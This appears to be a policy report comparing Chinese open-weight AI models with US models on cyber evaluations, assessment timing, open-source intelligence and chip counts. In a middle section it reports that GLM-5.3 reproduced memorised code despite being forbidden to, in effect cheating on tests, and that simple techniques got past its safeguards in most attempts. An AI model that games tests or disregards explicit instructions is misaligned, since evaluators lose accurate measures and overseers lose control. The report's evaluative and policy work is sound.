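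PortBench and the part of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks developers can't normally see. Public tests lose value with age because their questions and answers spread across the internet and into training data, and developers can tune models to the tests they expect journalists to quote. But held-out tasks can't explain the whole difference, since the hacking puzzles are public and V4 Pro did badly on them too. DeepSeek also chose which results to report. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones that flattered DeepSeek. CAISI's figure is therefore the better estimate of general ability.

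However, CAISI's own list of benchmarks changes, and the lag changes with it. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the overall ability of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro. Some of this improvement may come from dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, which was not among the 15 used for GLM-5.2's overall score. In CAISI's results, the two Chinese models scored within about two percentage points of each other on every benchmark they shared outside cyber, though GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles, with 39%.

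CAISI's findings on cost also changed after 2025, when a small American model cost less than DeepSeek's V3.1. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### Short cyber tasks and long attacks

A model's overall lag is a poor guide to the danger from hacking because mathematics counts as much as cyber skills in calculating it. CAISI therefore calculates a separate cyber score. On that score, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

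To get this result, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. For the American models, it switched off the external filters that block hacking requests. It left every model's trained refusals in place, so an attacker who removes GLM-5.2's might get somewhat more from it than CAISI did.

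The British institute, AISI, also found a four-month gap, using different tests. It gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones that a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Two government bodies thus agreed about the same model's cyber abilities, but they work closely together and may share blind spots.

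UK AISI's range of four to seven months reflects two kinds of test, not a margin of error. The four months come from short tasks, and the seven from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. V4 Pro did worse. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it fell below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in cyber when it came out. Chinese models have trailed further in carrying out a long operation than in the separate skills it needs. UK AISI treats its network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost its way in a long plan.

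The token limit also affects results, because models get further when they can work longer. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each run in the network, and it checked that raising the limits on the short tasks did not change which models were comparable. But the price of the same number of tokens varies widely between models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, and measures of lag based on equal tokens do not account for this.

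The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July produced much less evidence. UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, but used many more tasks to score every other model. Each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks concerns a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model earns partial credit for each milestone on the way to a full exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. But K3 produced no full exploits, while the strongest models averaged 20.

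Chance has a large effect on results from so few tasks, and the error bars on K3's ability were wider than any other model's. A model that fails 41 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 8 or 9% on tasks of this kind. A single benchmark also doesn't show whether K3 was weak at hacking in general or only at this branch of it.

K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated network, six more than GLM-5.2 but well short of the 28.5 averaged by the strongest US models. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A low rate may matter little to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). CNAS's argument for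 measuring danger in absolute terms is strong here, because K3 was far behind the leaders but could still occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network by itself.

### GLM-5.3 and the Japanese test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it had specifically trained the model to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That score put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the developer's own account China no longer lagged in this skill. On ExploitBench, Z.ai ranked GLM-5.3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it had tried.

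CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It scored the model at about 9.8 out of 16 (roughly 61%) on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article about a later test. In July CAISI had given Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models that alarmed UK AISI in April, 57% on the same benchmark. CAISI may have counted the two scores differently, because the September figure takes the best of three attempts at each task, which raises a score. If it counted both in the same way, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview on this benchmark about four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

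Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government body called the Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran the later test. Its account of how it nearly misjudged the model shows how much elicitation can matter. When the institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. Taken at face value, these scores meant that Z.ai's new flagship was much worse at hacking than its predecessor.

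The staff found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, and that the model's reasoning was recorded for only 6.4% of the exchanges. They then changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. The harness now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, kept the reasoning it received as part of the conversation, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, nearly 14 times the first result, and it reached the top tier of severity on 8 tasks. GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37 and reached the top tier on none. Because the staff changed all three settings at once, they can't tell which mattered most.

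The weights were the same in both runs, so the first result was a measurement error. The error was large enough to raise suspicion. If the faulty harness had produced 5 points instead of 0.61, the institute might well have published the figure. Smaller effects of this kind are probably common. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when the testers left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

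Even with a sound harness, scores depend on how attempts are counted, and the published figures for GLM-5.3 follow different rules. The Japanese institute gave the model one attempt per task. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes combining three attempts, so that a milestone reached in any of them counts, and Z.ai's result was about 8.70. That rule is more generous than CAISI's, which takes only the best single attempt of three, yet CAISI's score was higher by more than a point. CAISI seems to have got more out of GLM-5.3 than its own developer did, so a developer's figure is not always the highest.

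The Japanese institute ranked GLM-5.3 above Claude Opus 4.8, which had 5.22 points, but it had corrected the settings only for the GLM models and kept its earlier score for Opus. CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38%, or about 6.1 points, so GLM-5.3 would probably have stayed ahead even if the institute had corrected the settings for Opus too. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the institute cautioned that it had tested the browser component alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and that the flaws were already public. It also warned that a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

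### Memorised code and a competitor's test

When a model finds a publicly known flaw, it may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security research firm Irregular tested for this by planting flaws in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. Sometimes the remembered code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the knowledge is in the weights. In a separate test, Irregular expressly forbade reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway.

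This makes any score based on well-known code, including ExploitBench, a weaker measure of skill at discovering new flaws. It weakens the comparison between countries less, because Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models. The model's memory also helps an attacker whose target runs popular open-source software, just as it helped the model in the test.

Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. These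 results again suggest a longer lag in long attacks than in exploit writing.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders in April. They concluded that GLM-5.3 also had a strong ability to build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

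Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and their safeguards are part of the product. A finding that a cheap open rival is both powerful and unsafe helps its business and justifies its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. This interest hardly affects the conclusion about capability, because CAISI and the Japanese institute also found a large advance over GLM-5.2. The conclusion about safeguards has some independent support too. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's simulated attacks. But the figures of 64% to 100%, and the clean record of the Claude models beside them, come from Anthropic alone. They are also weak evidence about attackers who retrain the model.

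The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Model | Tester | What the test measured | Comparable US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
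| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains combined | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
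| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Index of cyber ability | Closed frontier as a whole | 6 to 7 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the estimates arises because they measure different things. DeepSeek's own figure is the real outlier. It is harder to judge whether the gap is closing, because UK AISI's new range of four to seven months rests on only two models, and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 would also fit the old range of six to ten months.

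A lag in months can also hide the size of the gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind the American frontier on cyber, yet it scored 21% on ExploitBench to Mythos Preview's 57%, because the frontier had jumped in April. The scores are more useful than the lag to a defender deciding what to patch.

### How soon the assessments came out

None of the assessments from November 2025 to October 2026 in the table below would have met the 72-hour limit that CNAS proposed.

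| Model | Announced | Weights public | Assessment published | Days from announcement | Days from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | Same day | CAISI, 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May | At most 30 | At most 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Same day | CAISI, 17 July | 31 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Planned by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 7 | 4 days before the planned date |
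| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug | About 28 Aug | CAISI, 17 Sept | 34 | About 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug | About 28 Aug | Anthropic, 29 Sept | 46 | About 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug | About 28 Aug | Japan's institute, 30 Oct | 77 | About 63 |

Part of the delay came after testing was finished. CAISI held its completed assessment of GLM-5.2 for nine days before publishing it. According to CNAS, the earlier assessments also came out well after the technical analysis was complete. A publication deadline could remove this kind of delay without making the assessments less accurate.

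An evaluation published late can already be wrong when it appears. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. But the far stronger GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for about five weeks, and the institute corrected its assessment at the end of the month. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking took 36 days, but the delay mattered little because the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

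But the GLM-5.3 case is also a strong argument against a strict 72-hour limit. The Japanese institute recorded a total running time of 74 hours and 28 minutes for its 41 tasks. Testers can finish sooner by running tasks in parallel, but someone must then read the logs, correct the settings and start again. If the institute had published its first result to meet a deadline, it would have told Japan's defenders that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless.

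CNAS's limit would work better for a short preliminary notice than for a full assessment. In the notice, testers could report results on one or two benchmarks, with margins of error, alongside the developer's own claims, and say whether they had reproduced any of the developer's scores. Trying to reproduce a score is quick, and it would have exposed the fault in the Japanese case, because Z.ai had published an ExploitBench score of about 8.70. A full assessment could follow within weeks.

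### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, while it ran more security checks and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It restricted the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher's view that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated.

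The delay gave Z.ai's security partners a chance to examine the model while Z.ai could still correct it or decide not to release it. It also gave defenders who believed Z.ai's scores two weeks' warning before attackers could run the model on their own machines. They had no such warning with GLM-5.2, because Z.ai released its weights immediately. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a site listing more than 2,400 flaws that it said its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

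Two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and the protection was meant to be temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It had described its safeguards as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after the release.

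Such a delay gives a foreign institute a chance to publish its assessment before the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3, when Moonshot's planned release gave them up to 11 days. If they had repeated their seven-day schedule with GLM-5.3, an assessment would have appeared on 21 August, a week before the weights. With CNAS's 72-hour timeline, it would have appeared on 17 August. CAISI's assessment came about 20 days after the weights. Z.ai's restrictions may have been an obstacle, since an institute outside the trusted-access programme could not have measured the most important functions.

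The developer decides whether to leave such an interval, and no foreign institute can require one. Z.ai and Moonshot each left one for a single model in the summer of 2026.

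## What open sources show about foreign laboratories

Outsiders can test a model only once it is available, but a laboratory's papers, hiring and finances provide public information well before then. In late 2024, such information already included most of the technical news that surprised Washington when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

### Papers and their authors

A model card, the short data sheet that developers publish with a model, usually gives test scores and instructions for use. A full technical paper can also reveal how the developer trained the model, and from that an outsider can estimate the compute. The usual rule of thumb is

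training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

because a computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek also reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. Dividing the operations by the chip-time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, around a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is realistic, so the reported numbers are consistent, and any specialist could have checked this in December 2024. The check can't reveal any failed runs that DeepSeek left out.

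The easiest way to mislead with a paper is to leave things out, but readers caused much of the confusion about the cost of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million and wrote that this excluded earlier research and experiments, yet many people took it for the whole cost of building the model. DeepSeek also calculated the figure as if it rented its chips by the hour, so it leaves out what the company spent on buying chips and infrastructure, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out.

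An estimate of training compute can be far off if the number of parameters active for each token is missing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The paper lists a trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, the estimate implies that only about 70 billion parameters are active for each token. If all of them were active, the estimate would be 14 times higher.

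Papers also name a laboratory's staff. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, matched the 222 authors of five DeepSeek papers to OpenAlex, a public database of research, and found that 31 people had worked on all five. Johnston and Zegart (2026) updated the study in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* and counted 80 researchers with a past or present US affiliation, most of them now in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. His claim covered only that team, so the study doesn't refute it, but outsiders can use author lists to check such claims. Laboratories can stop publishing the names if they worry that rivals will poach their staff.

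### Filings, contracts and official documents

A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts and can face penalties for lying in them. Z.ai's listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 made public the kind of financial detail that CAISI included in its assessment of GLM-5.2. MiniMax also listed there and raised $619 million, according to Luong. Filings show what a laboratory can afford, but annual accounts cover a year that has already ended, and a prospectus is also a sales document that may overstate the company's technology. Filings would not have helped before R1, because DeepSeek got all its money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and so had no outside investors to inform.

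Patents appear even later, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after it is filed. Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023, so an application from its first month would normally have become public in January 2025, just as R1 came out. A company can also file trivial patents in bulk and keep its best methods secret. Patents are better evidence of how AI is spreading through an economy. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, uses them this way and found China ahead on this measure in many industries.

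Job advertisements can be an early sign of a laboratory's plans, because it has to recruit people before they can build anything. An advertisement for engineers who can link thousands of chips suggests that the laboratory is preparing a large training run. But the company may never fill the post, and it can hide its plans by using a vague description or a recruitment agency. Some hiring information also reveals how a laboratory works but not what it is building. For example, Chinese press reports summarised in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* showed that the company preferred people with no more than five years' work experience.

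Procurement notices identify a laboratory's customers. The State Department official's claims about DeepSeek and the Chinese military rested partly on such notices. The buyer writes the notice, so the laboratory has little control over it, but an army can buy through intermediaries or stop publishing sensitive tenders. Notices for a particular model usually appear after its release, so they provide little early warning and are better evidence of use.

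Chinese policy documents can reveal goals years in advance. The State Council's 2017 plan, for example, aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Such plans show what officials want and will fund, but little about what any laboratory can do. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the city of Hangzhou's computing subsidies, worth up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year, should have led analysts to watch companies there. That was harder than it looks in hindsight, because Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou and a subsidy open to every model developer in the city doesn't single out DeepSeek. China's register of public AI services had 302 entries by January 2025, so it doesn't single out the most important developers either. It also omits models that a laboratory uses only internally.

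Safety reports would be the most useful documents to a civilian institute, but SemiAnalysis's review found them for very few Chinese models. Some Chinese research bodies also run safety tests. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents and found three institutions doing substantial work. This included testing whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. A developer that reports its own results can choose easy tests to look safe. It can also have a reason to stress the danger, as Z.ai did when it advertised GLM-5.3's skill at finding software flaws.

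### What DeepSeek had published before R1

High-Flyer had announced by May 2023 that it was building language models, and DeepSeek's later publications gave more specific notice.

| Date | Publication | Time before R1 | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2, with weights and a paper | About 8 months | A design that needed far less memory, and prices about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's |
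| July 2024 | Interview with Liang, in Chinese | About 6 months | DeepSeek wanted to build human-level AI, and its main obstacle was the ban on advanced chips |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model to try online | 61 days | Results level with OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks |
| 26 December 2024 | V3, with weights and a paper | 25 days | The chips and chip-hours used, and the existence of R1 |

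The November preview comes closest to a warning in the sense used here, since it named a capability and showed that DeepSeek already had it. DeepSeek (2024) also promised that open models were "coming soon". The company published no model card and few technical details, as Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted, but anyone could send the model 50 messages a day. A forum post, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, reported that the model matched o1-preview in a test of high-school competition mathematics, which suggested that DeepSeek had not merely tuned it to the benchmarks. The post also reported that it was worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. The V3 paper then described using a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, so R1 plainly existed by late December.

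Several people outside government had noticed DeepSeek. The July interview reported that the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview on 27 November, 54 days before R1's release, and its *Deepseek* introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

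### Missing or ignored?

DeepSeek's R1 still surprised Washington. Meyer (2025) described the new administration's reaction in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. The administration had taken office the day R1 came out, but senior Biden officials said they were surprised too, according to The Cipher Brief. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard" (*How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Mint, 2025).

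It is much more likely that people with access to the technical facts paid no attention to them than that the facts were missing. The cost figure for V3 appeared in December and "was just sitting there", Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, said in an interview. A month later, after R1, the same figure helped cause a panic in which Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value, although nobody had learned anything new about V3's cost since December.

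Washington was watching at least one other Chinese AI laboratory. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist on 16 January 2025, four days before DeepSeek released R1, according to Luong. Chau, who follows technology policy in Washington, wrote in From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* of never hearing DeepSeek mentioned there in 2024. This is one person's experience, and Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as that autumn, so some officials knew of the company.

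No public document showed how many chips DeepSeek had or how much it had spent in total, and nobody could have predicted from its papers that its app would top the download charts. What the agencies knew also remains secret. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that no proper warning reached them. This is reasonable, but an agency may have written a warning that nobody read. The critics also benefit from hindsight. China had seven large-model start-ups besides its technology giants, and a fair test of the commentators who picked DeepSeek would also count the other companies they praised that did not succeed.

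OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). That was about right if the lead is measured from the release of o1-preview in September 2024 to the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. But the lead was less than seven weeks if measured from the full o1, which OpenAI released in December and which DeepSeek said R1 matched. An official who had only OpenAI's summary could not have known how much the size of the lead depended on the model chosen.

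Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, told a House subcommittee that the real problem was a shortage of government staff with the technical skill to interpret foreign models, so Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. The Cipher Brief also blames the heavy bureaucratic hurdles that intelligence analysts had to clear before they could contact American companies, where many of the people who understood DeepSeek's papers worked. But AI companies and investors had the skills and faced no such hurdles, and R1 surprised many of them too. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* attributes this partly to their belief that the American lead was insurmountable, which hiring engineers would not by itself correct.

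### The outside research groups

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates Chinese documents and explains technical developments to policymakers. After DeepSeek released R1, CSET used the V3 paper to correct the popular conclusion that the model proved export controls had failed. DeepSeek could have bought its H800 chips lawfully, because they were legal to sell to China until October 2023. CSET also translated a Shanghai newspaper's interview about DeepSeek with Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese brain scientist. Such articles show how Chinese scientists understood DeepSeek's success, though state-supervised newspapers have reasons to celebrate it.

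Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a paper for the commission, Luong used the index to show Chinese models closing in on American ones between 2023 and 2026. The paper also draws on prices, investment figures and Chinese plans, and it shows how uncertain public estimates are. One estimate put the 2025 capital spending of China's main cloud companies at under $40 billion, while another put Chinese AI capital spending as high as $98 billion.

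The paper has mistakes that a technical reader would catch. One table lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 as the base models for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and used Qwen and Llama for smaller models that it trained on R1's outputs. The same table lists an "R2 Speciale", apparently the model that the text correctly calls V3.2-Speciale. These are small errors in a useful paper, but the first would matter to an official deciding how far DeepSeek depends on American technology.

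Recorded Future's methods are the closest to those of an intelligence agency. It gathers evidence on funding, talent, patents, regulation and models, and qualifies its judgements with words such as "likely" and "almost certainly". In May 2025 it put Chinese models three to six months behind, based largely on public rankings in which users vote for the better of two answers. Fist's estimate, given in testimony a month earlier, was about eight months, partly because it counted from the date when a comparable American model reportedly finished training. Recorded Future also counted papers accepted from 2021 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 643 from Tsinghua University and 228 from Huawei. Such a count favours large institutions, but DeepSeek was important because of a few papers, and recognising their importance required reading them.

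CNAS turns this kind of evidence into policy proposals, such as its 72-hour limit.

These groups are not fully independent of one another. Luong uses Epoch AI's index. CSET, ChinaTalk and the House Select Committee all used SemiAnalysis's estimates of DeepSeek's chips. CNAS (2025) lists Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk as an adjunct fellow. When several of them agree, it is worth checking whether they had separate evidence.

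### What reaches CAISI and UK AISI

The clearest cases are the developers' own documents. CAISI used DeepSeek's technical report and information about Z.ai's finances in its assessments, and UK AISI used developers' advertised prices in its cost estimates.

Evidence that the outside groups' work reaches either institute is harder to find. Staff there may well read it, but the public record mostly shows it going to Congress. Luong wrote for a congressional commission, and Fist testified to a House subcommittee.

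Fist proposed a more direct approach, in which a team at NIST, perhaps inside the AI Safety Institute, would predict the capabilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code and other signs. The team would combine these predictions with information from intelligence agencies and American developers. Three months later the government's AI action plan assigned CAISI, the renamed institute, to research Chinese models. Oliver Guest, of the think tank IAPS, welcomed the plan's wider effort to monitor foreign projects because open sources had pointed to DeepSeek months before officials in Washington noticed. The assessments CAISI has published since then cover models that were already available, so they don't show whether it also makes the predictions Fist wanted.

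### Are the sources closing?

Chinese laboratories still publish a great deal. Luong found in March 2026 that most of them released their weights and code. Liang promised in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed, and the company published V4 Pro's weights in April 2026.

The exceptions include some of the most important models. Qwen3-Max, which had the most training compute of any Chinese model in Luong's comparison for 2025, is closed. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and restricted its cyber functions. These cases suggest that Chinese developers are limiting access to some of their top models, but they are too few to establish a general move away from open release. The same may be happening in the United States. Luong cites reports that Meta, long the main exception among mostly closed American developers, might keep its next flagship model proprietary.

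Access to Chinese data was already poor. CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from parts of its collection in 2023. Central government budgets are so opaque that Recorded Future could make only a low-confidence estimate of spending on AI research, on the order of several billion dollars a year. Both problems limit what analysts abroad can check, though neither shows that access worsened in 2025 or 2026.

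Outsiders could lose a lot of warning time if laboratories published even slightly less. If DeepSeek had not released its November preview and the V3 paper, outsiders would have lost the two clearest signs that R1 was coming. The preview alone gave them 61 days' warning.

The companies' need for money is also creating other sources of information. Z.ai and MiniMax now have shareholders to inform. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in 2024 but has since taken on investors, and minutes of Liang's talk to them were leaked. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, he discussed open-source models and compared AI in China and the United States. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* used the minutes to analyse the company's management and business model. Liang had reasons to sound confident in front of investors, and whoever leaked the minutes chose what outsiders could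 read.

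## Chip acquisition as evidence of capability

Governments watch advanced chips because they can count them and because the number a laboratory has limits what it can train. A laboratory can stop publishing papers, but it still needs thousands of these chips to train a large model. Nvidia designs most of the chips that Chinese laboratories want. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, has a serial number, and needs a building with power and cooling. Talent and ideas also matter, but they are much harder to count.

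### The arithmetic of a training run

The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token works only if the model's design is known. An analyst who knows only the hardware needs a different formula:

training operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another.

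For DeepSeek's V3, both methods give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the H800s ran at a third of their peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. The declared 2,788,000 chip-hours amount to about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, on 2,048 chips.

The V3 paper describes only one training run, on 2,048 chips. That is about 3% of the at least 60,000 chips that the House Select Committee's 2025 report attributed to DeepSeek. The rest, if they existed, could have been used for experiments, failed training runs or the chatbot, so the paper is consistent with DeepSeek having either 2,048 chips or 60,000.

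Analysts can also use the hardware formula to estimate how much compute a laboratory could use for a future model. If a laboratory obtained 10,000 H100s, which do arithmetic as fast as H800s, and ran them for 90 days at the same utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times V3's total. That is roughly the most compute the laboratory could put into one model in that time.

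### Stockpiles and smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips in between. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on H800s stockpiled before the tighter ban took effect. Chips can therefore remain useful for years after purchase, and an analyst who tracks only new shipments will miss them.

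Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from press reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

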